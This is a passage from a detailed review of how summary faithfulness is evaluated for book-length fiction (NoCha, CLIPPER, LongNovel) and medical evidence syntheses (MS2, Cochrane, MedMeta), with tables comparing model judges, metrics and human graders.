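The size of this overestimate is unknown, and the rate from StorySumm can't simply be applied to books. StorySumm counts whole summaries, and one small error can make a summary unfaithful, while FABLES counts single claims. Many of the StorySumm stories also depend on a twist or an unstated fact, so they may be harder to summarise than a conventional novel.

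Rankings of summarisers may be wrong too, because annotators may miss a larger share of some models' errors than of others'. Among the summaries that StorySumm's annotators rejected, all three annotators had agreed on the error in 9 of 15 from older models but only 5 of 20 from newer ones. If newer models make subtler mistakes, people will miss more of them, and the labels will exaggerate how much the models have improved.

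Evaluators could recheck the claims on which a judge and the annotators disagreed. In FABLES, Claude 3 Opus rejected 31 claims that the annotators had accepted. Its score treats all of them as the judge's mistakes, but some may be errors that the annotators missed. People who know the novels could recheck all 31 claims in a few hours, though they would have to compare each one with the text, not just decide whether the judge's objection sounds convincing.

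## LongNovel: model judges that must read up to 100,000 tokens

StorySumm's annotators missed errors partly because nobody knew in advance where the errors were. A test avoids this problem if someone who knows the book deliberately writes a false claim about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a collection built this way to test whether a model can check claims about a whole novel. In LongNovel, which appeared in August 2026, models judge whole summaries instead.

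### NoCha's pairs of claims

The researchers found 23 people who had recently read new novels. Each wrote a true statement about a book and then a false one about the same event or character, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. For example, one true statement about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup* is that the character Nusis can't work out which portal a certain key opens, because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning. The false one is that she can. The collection has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, which average 127,000 tokens, and 63 of the books were published in 2023 or 2024. The researchers keep most of the collection private so that developers can't train models on it.

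Each pair contains a true claim and a false one. A model receives the whole book with one claim at a time, and scores a point only if it labels both claims in the pair correctly. For the ferry novel, one claim might say that Marta burns the ledger and the other that Joss does. A model that accepts every claim gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets 25 percent of the pairs. The rule also withholds credit for some correct answers that come from poor reading. One pair concerned a murder mystery whose narrator hints early on at how the first victim dies. A model found the hints when it checked the true claim, but reported that there were none when it checked the false one.

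The table gives the percentages that the six commercial models of 2024 got right.

| Judge | True claims | False claims | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 75.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2 | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7 | 83.7 | 48.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3 | 83.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 | 78.8 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7 | 78.1 | 34.2 |

The rows cover somewhat different sets of novels because some novels exceeded a model's context window and the Gemini models rejected many others. No open-weight model did better than guessing.

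Pair scores look worse than the single-claim scores they come from. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on single claims was 76.7 percent, about what Claude 3 Opus achieved as a whole-book judge in FABLES. The published human accuracy of 97.4 percent is also for single claims, based on other readers of six of the books, who agreed with 148 of 152 labels. It shouldn't be compared directly with the pair score of 55.8 percent. But even if the four disagreements all fell in different pairs, people would have got 72 of 76 pairs right, or 95 percent, which is still far higher.

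For 121 pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book one needs to decide each pair. One or two sentences were enough for 12 percent of the pairs, a longer passage was enough for 40 percent, and 48 percent required reasoning over the whole book. The commercial models got 59.8 percent right when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6 percent when a longer passage was enough, and 41.6 percent when the whole book was needed.

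NoCha also provides unusually well-controlled evidence that length itself causes errors. Four of the books are short story collections, so Karpinska and colleagues tested models on the same claims with only the relevant story in the prompt and then with the whole collection, about 129,000 tokens. The longer input lowered Claude 3 Opus's pair accuracy by as much as 44.5 points, while the Gemini models' accuracy changed little.

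The models sometimes labelled a claim correctly but gave a wrong reason. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for books they knew. Among correctly labelled claims, 17 percent of Claude 3 Opus's explanations contained mistakes, as did 66 percent of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. GPT-4o rightly rejected one claim about a thriller but quoted a sentence that isn't in the book. An editor who wants to correct a summary would need the right reason as well as the right label.

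The highest score that *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports from the NoCha leaderboard is 67.4 percent, by OpenAI's o1-preview. That figure is from February 2025, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Training judges on synthetic claims

Getting training data from people costs about $1.70 per claim, which is too expensive. Pham and colleagues used CLIPPER, a method in which models write the pairs, to produce 19,000 claims about 479 novels from Project Gutenberg.

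They first tried giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a whole novel and asking for pairs. Only 27 percent of the claims they checked were free of problems. Some "false" claims were true, and many explanations cited the wrong chapters. CLIPPER therefore shortens the book before any claims are written:

1. Claude writes an outline of each chapter, with five to seven main events, and GPT-4o writes a summary of the whole book.
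2. Claude picks two or three events from the outlines and writes a true claim, a false version of it and an explanation for each.
3. Claude removes duplicates, and GPT-4o checks the remaining claims against the outlines.

This raised the share without problems to 83 percent and cost five cents per claim. The check in step 3 is weak because it uses the outline rather than the book. If an outline of the ferry novel wrongly includes Joss's confession, GPT-4o will confirm the claim that he confesses, and a judge trained on it will learn to accept an error. In the sample the researchers checked by hand, 9 percent of claims were wrong about the book or belonged to a faulty pair.

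Training on these claims raised the share of pairs that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judged correctly from 27.9 to 76.0 percent on CLIPPER's test set. On NoCha, the share rose only from 16.5 to 32.2 percent, a little better than guessing. Pham and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of claim. CLIPPER's claims are about events prominent enough to appear in an outline, while people often ask about details that an outline omits. A judge can therefore do well on claims like those it trained on but be of little use for others.

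### How LongNovel makes faithful and unfaithful summaries

NoCha and CLIPPER test single claims about a sentence long. In *LongNovel*, the judge gets a summary of roughly 900 to 1,500 words with its source, and scores the summary's consistency from 0 to 5. Scores of 0 to 2 count as unfaithful and scores of 3 to 5 as faithful. A summary with a small error can therefore count as faithful, which StorySumm's definition does not allow.

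About half of the sources are Chinese novels, and the rest are English books from BookSum. The researchers joined consecutive chapters or passages until they had about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens. These lengths depend on the tokenizer. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses more tokens for Chinese, so the longest sources average 140,000 tokens by its count.

For each Chinese passage, one person wrote a summary and two others revised it. The English passages already had study-guide summaries. Gemini 3 Pro then condensed the joined human summaries into one, which became a faithful test item. A model scored each condensed version against the reference, and a score below 4 out of 5 triggered a second attempt. Two methods produced the other test items.

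GPT-4o and two smaller models summarised the source. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 independently scored each summary and explained their scores, then Gemini 3 Flash read both assessments and made the final decision. The errors in these summaries occurred naturally, but the labels depend on other models.

**Injected errors.** A program extracted names, organisations and numbers from a human-written summary, and a model rewrote the summary to include one to three types of error. The eight types are wrong entities, wrong numbers, wrong relationships, wrong events, wrong time order, wrong causes, reversed meanings and invented events. In the original summary of *Sense and Sensibility*, for example, Fanny persuades her husband to give his sisters nothing. In the altered version, she persuades him to provide for them generously, and her brother Edward becomes Robert.

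The test set has 600 summaries, half of them faithful. There are 200 summaries at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones. Of the 600, 212 are condensed human summaries, 156 contain injected errors, and 232 went through arbitration. If all the condensed summaries count as faithful, 144 of the 300 unfaithful summaries and 88 of the 300 faithful ones came from arbitration.

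Two researchers checked 204 of the 600 summaries. Their agreement on whether a summary was unfaithful was 0.90 (apparently Cohen's kappa), and they settled disagreements by discussion. Their task was easier than the judges' because they compared a faithful and an unfaithful summary side by side, as in NoCha, so any difference between the two pointed to a possible error. A model judge sees only one summary. If the 204 were spread evenly over the test set, about 150 of the arbitration labels came from models alone. Like StorySumm's human labels, these may miss errors, in which case a judge that finds them is penalised.

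### Does accuracy fall as the source gets longer?

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent at each length. The last two columns show the percentage of unfaithful summaries the judge caught and the percentage of faithful ones it accepted at 100,000 tokens.

| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 82 | 84 |
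| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 | 78 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 36 | 98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 | 32 | 84 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 | 0 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

The strongest judges in *LongNovel* don't consistently score lower on longer sources, although the paper reports a downward trend among both commercial and open models. DeepSeek-v4-flash improved by 4.5 points between the shortest and longest sources. GPT-5.2-chat had its best result at 64,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 9 points between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and then hardly changed.

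The samples are also small. At 100,000 tokens, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 58 to 76 for Claude, 65 to 82 for GPT-5.2-chat and 75 to 90 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. By a rough calculation from the published catch and acceptance rates, the margin of error is about 11 points for Claude's 8.5-point drop and about 10 points for GPT-5.2-chat's 4.5-point drop. Either drop could be due to chance, and so could DeepSeek-v4-flash's improvement. The true margins are probably wider, because several of the long items must come from the same novel.

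The evidence of a decline is stronger for older and smaller models. DeepSeek-v3 caught 58 percent of unfaithful summaries at 16,000 tokens but only 36 percent at 100,000, while it accepted nearly every faithful one. Its balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens was the same as Claude's, but its errors were mostly in accepting unfaithful summaries, whereas Claude rejected a third of the faithful ones.

Even a clear decline would be hard to attribute to source length, because the four sets contain different passages and the summaries get longer along with the sources. The mix of error types also varies, with injected errors accounting for about 48 percent of the unfaithful summaries at 16,000 tokens, 61 percent at 32,000 and 40 percent at 100,000. NoCha's short-story comparison avoids this problem because only the amount of surrounding text changes. LongNovel would need a similar comparison, such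 as judging the same summary of three chapters with and without the surrounding chapters.

Some errors were much harder to catch than others at any length. GPT-5.2-chat correctly identified 83 percent of the wrong numbers, but only 36 percent of the errors in time order. These figures count an error as identified only if the judge explained the same error that the label describes, so a lucky rejection didn't count. Wrong numbers can still be hard to catch, though. In one historical novel, an emperor sends 70,000 troops abroad and leads 40,000 others against a rebellion. The summary said that the 70,000 troops put down the rebellion, and a DeepSeek-v4 model gave it full marks.

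### Judges that don't give a verdict

Llama's balanced accuracy was 0 percent, below the roughly 50 percent expected from a coin toss, because the researchers counted every reply without a valid score as wrong. They read all such replies from Llama and found that it had either repeated itself endlessly or written a summary of the novel instead of judging the summary it was given. At the two longest settings, it never returned a usable score.

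Counting these replies as wrong is reasonable for a benchmark, since a judge that doesn't answer is useless. But a missing score is less dangerous than a wrong verdict, because a program can detect the missing score and send the summary to another judge, but can't detect that a judge has accepted an invented confession.

Missing answers probably also explain why MiniCheck, the small specialised checker from the StorySumm tests, fell to 31 percent. It caught at most 2 percent of the unfaithful summaries at any length. It correctly labelled 98 percent of the faithful summaries at the shortest length, but 62 percent at the longest. In StorySumm, by contrast, it rejected nearly everything.

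MiniCheck may still be useful for long sources despite these results. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* that it normally splits a source into chunks and keeps the best score. They tested it on eight collections of news articles, reports, scientific papers and stories, whose average source length ranged from about 770 to 7,600 words. Its average balanced accuracy was 59.6 percent with fixed-length chunks. This rose to 63.3 percent when they had it check each summary sentence against each document or section separately, close to the 64.1 percent that GPT-4o achieved with the full text. Neither score is high, but MiniCheck is much cheaper to run.

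### Fine-tuning and the limits of injected errors

Fine-tuning (further training) on LongNovel's own examples helped small models considerably. Qwen3-8B improved from 56.8 to 77.3 percent at 16,000 tokens and from 48.0 to 76.0 percent at 100,000, although its training examples were no longer than about 32,000 tokens. It then scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every length. Qwen3-32B improved from 58.0 to 72.0 percent at 100,000 tokens.

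CLIPPER's results are a reason for caution here, because the training and test summaries come from the same process. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on summaries from arbitration, it scored 57.7 at 16,000 tokens, hardly better than with no training. Nearly all the improvement at that length came from adding the rest of the training set, which includes the injected errors. The researchers conclude that injected errors make good training data. They may be right, but the full set is also more than twice as large. The test set also contains errors made with the same eight prompts, so the model may have learned to recognise the style of those errors.

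A judge could also learn to tell the writers apart, because about 70 percent of the faithful test summaries are human-written text condensed by Gemini 3 Pro, and about half of the unfaithful ones come from GPT-4o or weaker models. Running the fine-tuned judge without the source would help settle this. If it still scored well above 50 percent, some of its success would not come from checking the novel.

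Injected errors have other limits even when the labels are right. A changed sentence can conflict with the rest of the summary. If a model changes one sentence of the ferry summary so that Joss sells the ferry, but a later sentence still mentions the money Marta got for it, a judge can spot the contradiction without opening the book, much as BooookScore does. With the famous English novels, a judge may also catch an error from memory, such as Edward Ferrars being called Robert.

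The balance of error types is also artificial. It ensures that rare errors appear often enough to measure, but FABLES showed that natural errors are much less evenly spread. A judge's average score on LongNovel therefore doesn't predict what share of natural errors it would catch. LongNovel doesn't test whether judges notice omissions.

### How false alarms add up

Judging a long summary in pieces lets the judge focus on a few sentences at a time. In LongNovel's version, the program splits the source into blocks of 3,500 characters and the summary into segments of about 75 characters, usually one English sentence. It compares each segment with a stretch of nearby blocks. If a segment scores 2 or less, the judge scores it again using the full source. If the second score is also low, the program rejects the whole summary and stops.

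A faithful summary has to pass every one of these checks. Let *a* be the chance that the judge wrongly rejects a faithful segment, and *n* the number of segments. If the mistakes are independent, then:

chance of rejecting a faithful summary = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

With *a* = 0.02 and 40 segments, the chance is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent. A judge that correctly accepts 98 percent of faithful segments would therefore reject more than half of faithful summaries of this length. The chance is 18 percent with 10 segments and 87 percent with 100. To keep it to 5 percent with 40 segments, the judge could wrongly reject only about one faithful segment in 780.

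In practice, mistakes tend to cluster. A judge that confuses two characters may reject every sentence about them, so its errors fall in one summary instead of several. The true rate is then lower than the formula gives.

LongNovel's results still show the effect. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3 accepted 98 percent of faithful summaries when it judged them whole and 16 percent when it judged them in pieces. The share of unfaithful summaries it caught rose from 38 to 86 percent, but its balanced accuracy was only 51 percent. At 100,000 tokens, it accepted 8 percent of faithful summaries. GPT-5.2-chat hardly changed. At 64,000 tokens, the share of faithful summaries it accepted fell from 82 percent whole to 80 percent in pieces, and the share of unfaithful ones it caught rose from 80 to 86 percent. If each summary had 40 segments, the 64,000-token acceptance rates for summaries judged in pieces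 would correspond to false-alarm rates of about 4.5 percent per segment for DeepSeek-v3 and 0.6 percent for GPT-5.2-chat.

The higher catch rates partly reflect summaries that were rejected for the wrong reason. Suppose a summary has 39 faithful segments and one false one, and the judge misses the false one. If the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of faithful segments, as before, it still has a 55 percent chance of rejecting the summary because of a faithful segment. The verdict is right, but anyone who acts on the explanation will delete a true statement and keep the false one.

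A simple remedy is to report the share of accepted segments instead of a single verdict, as FABLES does with claims, but a serious fabrication then lowers the score no more than a correct segment wrongly rejected.

Combining several judges didn't help much. A majority vote of DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than DeepSeek-v4-flash alone at either of the longer lengths.

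### Judges and the order of the text

A judge's judgment of a summary of unrelated news articles should not depend on which article comes first. Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this by ranking the documents or sections of each source by their similarity to the summary, then placing the most similar ones at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt. The table gives GPT-4o's balanced accuracy against human labels. The last row is the unweighted average of the five above it.

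| Collection | Original order | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| Chemistry papers | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| PubMed papers | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| MultiNews | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| DiverseSumm (news) | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Average | 62.1 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 63.1 |

The order changed the score by up to 7.8 points. The largest change was on MultiNews, where the articles are already in random order and only 90 summaries are labelled, so some of the difference may be chance. Wan and colleagues conclude that the judge does worst when the relevant text is in the middle. The averages support this by less than two points, and on the PubMed papers the judge did better with the relevant text in the middle than in the original order. The evidence that order matters is stronger than the evidence about which order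 is worst.

They also found that models summarise documents in the middle of the input less faithfully than those at the beginning or end. If judges have the same weakness, they are least reliable on the middle documents, where errors are most common.

They recommend checking each document separately and keeping the highest score for each sentence, so that document order doesn't matter. With GPT-4o, this lowered accuracy by less than a point. The method suits a collection of news articles, where one article usually supports a sentence. For a novel, taking the highest score would bring back the problem of ignoring a later chapter that reverses an earlier one. Evaluators also can't shuffle a novel's chapters to test whether the chapters' position affects a verdict.

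A judge's score depends partly on whether the prompt places the summary before or after the source, which an evaluator can choose. LongNovel's main results come from prompts with the summary after the source. When the researchers put the summary first, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score at 64,000 tokens fell from 68 to 40 percent, and it accepted only 24 percent of the faithful summaries. At the same length, GPT-5.2-chat lost only 3 points and Qwen3-8B gained 8. The differences between models in LongNovel might therefore shrink or grow with another layout.

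### Newer models

No one appears to have published a test of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or any later frontier model as a judge of book-length summaries. The closest recent tests measure other skills. *VELC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated July 2026) gives both models contexts of 850,000 tokens or more and has them confirm or reject a claim about a particular number. The model has to find one value and compare it with another, so the task is more like checking NoCha's sentence-level claims than its whole-book ones. Epoch AI describes Fiction.liveBench as having 36 questions about 30 long stories. To answer them, a model must follow the order of events and infer what characters know, but it never has to decide whether a summary is right.

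## Medical evidence reviews: metrics that disagree with expert readers

A novel usually has one version of events, so a supporting passage is normally enough to verify a claim about it. Clinical studies of the same treatment often disagree, and a synthesis can report each of them accurately but still reach the wrong conclusion. To resolve such conflicts, medical researchers write systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a question using a set procedure. Many include a meta-analysis, which combines the results statistically. Anyone grading a synthesis of these studies has to know what each one found and how much weight it should get.

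### Five trials with a misleading majority

Suppose that five small trials compare an invented migraine drug with a placebo. A negative difference means fewer migraine days with the drug.

| Trial | Participants | Difference in migraine days per month | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 50 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| C | 50 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| D | 200 | +1.2 | 0.5 | 4 |
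| E | 200 | +0.8 | 0.5 | 4 |

The standard error measures how much a result would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, a trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The combined result is the weighted average:

(−0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 4 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.8) / 11 = +0.62

Patients on the drug therefore had more migraine days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.21.

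A model might write, "Most trials found fewer migraine days with the drug, which suggests that it helps prevent migraine." The first half is true, but the conclusion is backwards. A checker that compares the conclusion with each trial separately and keeps the best score would still accept it, because trial A supports it. ROUGE would also miss the error because it measures word overlap, and writing "reduces" instead of "increases" would hardly lower a summary's score, as with the reversed sentence about Marta and Joss.

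Reviewers also consider how well each study was designed, and may decide that the evidence is too weak to support any conclusion. In that case, a synthesis can be wrong just because it is worded too confidently.

### MS² and the Cochrane reviews

Two collections of published reviews provide most of the test material. *MS2* (DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) contains about 20,000 systematic reviews and the 470,000 studies they summarise. A model receives a review's research question and the abstracts of its studies, 23 on average, and has to write the review's overall finding. The reference summary, typically two sentences, comes from the review's own abstract. A program selected these sentences, and when the researchers checked the 4,519 it had selected for the test set, they corrected 1,109.

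They also used a classifier to label whether each text reports that a treatment increases an outcome, decreases it or makes no difference. Only 53.8 percent of the labels for individual studies matched those for the review. Some mismatches are probably classifier errors, but many conflicts are real. In one review of chemotherapy after lung cancer surgery, some studies report longer survival and others report no benefit.

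The researchers' own summariser, a small model called BART, wrote fluent text but often got the finding wrong. People judged that its summaries gave the same direction of effect as the references in 67 of 133 cases. A system that always reported a positive effect would have matched in 82. BART reported a positive effect in 19 of the 39 cases where the reviewers had found the evidence insufficient.

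The other collection contains about 4,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international non-profit. The inputs are again study abstracts, and the reference is the "Authors' Conclusions" section of each review's abstract.

### Rankings by metrics and by people

In 2022, the organisers of a competition ranked summarisers on both collections with ROUGE, BERTScore and Delta-EI. For *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023), Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues had people grade six of the Cochrane systems (five entries and a baseline). All six were small models trained on Cochrane reviews, and newer models have long replaced them.

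Two annotators with undergraduate training in biomedicine compared 597 summaries with the published conclusions. They judged each summary's fluency and whether it matched the conclusion's population (who was studied), intervention (the treatment) and outcome (what was measured). For each text, they also recorded the direction of the effect and the strength of the claim, from strong to "not enough evidence". On a sample that both annotated, they agreed well about direction, with a kappa of 0.78 for the generated summaries, but poorly about populations (0.33) and outcomes (0.24). Separately, five raters, only one of whom had biomedical training, made 452 choices about which of two summaries better reflected the published conclusion.

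The table gives the correlation of four metrics with the annotators' judgments of individual summaries.

| Metric | Population, intervention, outcome | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | −0.010 | 0.007 | −0.035 |
| BERTScore | 0.022 | 0.036 | −0.033 |
| Delta-EI (lower is better) | −0.080 | −0.060 | −0.054 |
| PIO-Overlap | 0.358 | 0.033 | 0.050 |

Delta-EI was designed to measure whether a summary and its reference agree on the direction of a treatment's effect. For each pair of treatment and outcome, a classifier estimates how likely each text is to report an increase, a decrease or no change, and the score is the distance between the two texts' estimates. These scores hardly tracked the annotators' judgments of direction. PIO-Overlap, which Wang and colleagues proposed, is the share of the reference's populations, interventions and outcomes that also appear in the summary.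 It tracked the judgments of direction fairly well, but it can't detect a reversed effect.

These metrics did not rank systems correctly on average, though metrics can do that even when they score single summaries poorly. In the table below, 1 is the best rank, and the last three columns are based on human judgments.

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Population, intervention, outcome | Direction | Preference |
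|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

ITTC-2 had the best ROUGE score but was the worst at matching the direction of the effect. SciSpace ranked first on BERTScore, but the raters put it last. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the annotators' judgments of population, intervention and outcome is −0.66, so systems with higher ROUGE scores tended to do worse on those judgments. With only six systems, a correlation of this size could be due to chance. The preference ranking is also unstable. When the researchers resampled the raters' choices, the new rankings had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the original. The results are good evidence that ROUGE and BERTScore rank these systems differently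 from people, but weak evidence that they reverse the human ranking.

The metrics also did not penalise stock phrases. "There is insufficient evidence to support the use" appeared in 65 percent of ITTC-2's summaries, while no eight-word phrase appeared in more than 1.5 percent of the human-written conclusions. The phrase states a medical finding, so a model that repeats it regardless of the evidence will sometimes be wrong about the trials.

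The annotators graded the summaries on agreement with the published conclusion and never compared them with the studies. The reviewers may have based that conclusion on details missing from the abstracts, so a summary could be faithful to everything the model received and still lose marks.

### Reordering and removing trials

In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) later tested summarisers without using reference summaries. Shuffling the trials shouldn't change the conclusion, but removing the most important ones often should. The team tried both changes on Cochrane reviews and on collections of film reviews, with models ranging from small trained summarisers to GPT-4.

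For the order test, they shuffled each set of trials 100 times (10 times for GPT-4, to save money) and generated a summary each time. A classifier called RobotReviewer then decided whether each summary reported a significant effect. If *p* is the share of summaries that do, the spread of the verdicts is their entropy:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H* is 0 if every order gives the same verdict and 1 if the verdicts split evenly. If 20 of 100 summaries of the migraine trials reported a significant effect and 80 did not, *H* would be 0.72. DeYoung and colleagues found that reordering changed the verdict for many reviews, and that GPT-4 was among the least affected.

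In the second test, they took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed some trials so that a new meta-analysis should go from finding a significant effect to finding none, or the reverse. In the migraine example, removing trials D and E leaves a combined result of −0.4 with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 0.7, so a good summary should no longer report a clear effect. GPT-4's verdicts matched the meta-analysis for 64 percent of the original reviews and 53 percent of the altered sets, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. About two thirds of the original reviews found no significant effect, so accuracy overstates performance on them. F1 averaged over the two verdicts is stricter, and it fell for ten of the 14 systems, including GPT-4 (from 0.63 to 0.51).

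RobotReviewer is often wrong, however, and even on human-written summaries its classifications matched the meta-analysis only 69 percent of the time. In one review, the authors wrote that ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom" in children with migraine, which was consistent with the meta-analysis, but RobotReviewer classified this as no significant difference. Some of the apparent sensitivity to order may therefore come from classification errors caused by changes in wording.

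The film results are more reliable because the program's sentiment scores for human-written summaries correlated well with the films' ratings (0.84). The researchers removed between 10 and 100 percent of the positive or negative reviews of films with mixed reception. The summaries' sentiment usually changed less than it should have, and tended to jump between positive and negative. The sentiment of GPT-4's summaries had a correlation of 0.68 with the sentiment of these altered sets, compared with 0.90 with the films' ratings on the original sets.

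If a model reaches opposite conclusions when given the same trials in a different order, at least one summary is wrong, and an evaluator can tell this without reading the trials. But the test doesn't show which summary is wrong, and passing it proves little, since a model that always wrote "there is insufficient evidence" would pass. Removing trials would expose that model, but the evaluator would then need each trial's effect and standard error to work out how the conclusion should change.

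To improve the summaries, DeYoung and colleagues generated several candidates and kept one that agreed with the majority of the trials, or none if no candidate did. This shortcut can discard a correct summary. It would do so in the migraine example, because only trial D is significant by itself and the majority verdict is therefore "no significant effect".

### Expert grading in 2025 and 2026

The problem with similarity scores persists in newer studies, which use better summarisers, though none appears to include a model released in 2026. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the study abstracts. In one condition, they first negated the factual claims in every abstract. The models repeated the false findings, yet BERTScore barely changed. For five of the seven models, it was slightly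 higher with the negated abstracts than with the real ones.

A panel of three model judges easily detected the effect of the altered abstracts, and Gemini's average score fell from 3.16 to 1.01 out of 5. But the judges could compare the models' conclusions with the published one. The models' conclusions may have been entirely faithful to the altered abstracts, and a judge given only those abstracts would have had no reason to reject them.

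For conclusions written without negated evidence, the judges' scores correlated with those of nine human annotators at 0.65 to 0.81. Ha and colleagues call these annotators medical experts, but they were pharmacists, biologists and people with a master's degree in biohealth, each with about two years' experience. The judges' and annotators' scores for single conclusions also differed a good deal. In the worst of the four comparisons, 95 percent of the differences were expected to fall between −1.4 and +2.0 points. The judges are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for approving a particular synthesis.

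Their success probably depends on having the published conclusion. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations with experts of 0.68 to 0.87 for a judge that had a reference answer and only 0.01 to 0.27 for one that didn't. That study graded medical reasoning rather than syntheses, but the difference is large. Someone who asks a model a new clinical question has no published review to give the judge.

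Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, had people with advanced degrees in biomedical fields grade summaries written by GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mistral 7B against the source abstracts. Automatic factuality metrics again did not track the human ratings, while GPT-4's ratings agreed with them better. However, the graders rated each summary against ten abstracts, one at a time, and the researchers averaged the results, which can penalise a correct synthesis of conflicting studies. In the migraine example, the correct conclusion agrees with only two of the five trials.

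Hsu and colleagues also had four other experts choose between pairs of summaries. These experts preferred the Cochrane reviewers' own text only 20 percent of the time and rarely found it the clearer or simpler of the two. They did not check either text against the studies, so their preferences are evidence about readability, not accuracy.

Practising specialists' preferences were different when other specialists wrote the human version. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten headache specialists each wrote a literature summary of 200 to 300 words to answer one question. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet answered all ten questions from abstracts they retrieved. The specialists then graded summaries on topics they hadn't written about, without knowing who or what had written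 them, and deducted a point from 10 for each flaw.

| Author | Correctness | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet is statistically significant, and the scores for correctness are almost identical. Yet the graders chose the specialist's summary as the best of the four in 26 of 50 evaluations, nearly twice as often as Sonnet's. Their comments suggest this was partly because they valued medication doses, well-chosen references, and signs that the writer had combined the studies and drawn on clinical experience. Lozano and colleagues conclude that scores for correctness, completeness and conciseness don't fully capture what experts want. The 200 assessments took more than 120 hours, or over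 half an hour each, even though the summaries were short and the graders already knew the field.

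## Summary of a Haystack: document collections whose contents are known in advance

Most document collections, unlike the studies in MedMeta, don't come with a published conclusion to grade a summary against. For *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) first made a short list of statements that a good summary should contain, then had language models write documents with that content. A grader can therefore compare a summary with the list without reading the documents.

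The name refers to an older test in which a model has to find one planted sentence, the "needle", in a long text. By 2024, several models had nearly perfect scores on that test.

### Writing documents to fit the answer

Each collection, or haystack, has a topic, such as three students discussing how to prepare for an exam. The construction has four steps:

1. A model proposes about ten subtopics, such as managing stress. They must not overlap, and each must have room for at least three specific statements.
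2. The model writes five to ten of these statements, called insights, for each subtopic. An insight should mention a number, a date or a name. One is that a student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes every morning.
3. A program picks insights at random from different subtopics, and a model writes a document of about 750 words that includes all of them.
4. Step 3 repeats until there are 100 documents, with every insight in at least five.

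Laban and colleagues made five collections of conversations and five of news articles, averaging 93,000 tokens and 62 insights each. GPT-4o did most of the writing, and GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations.

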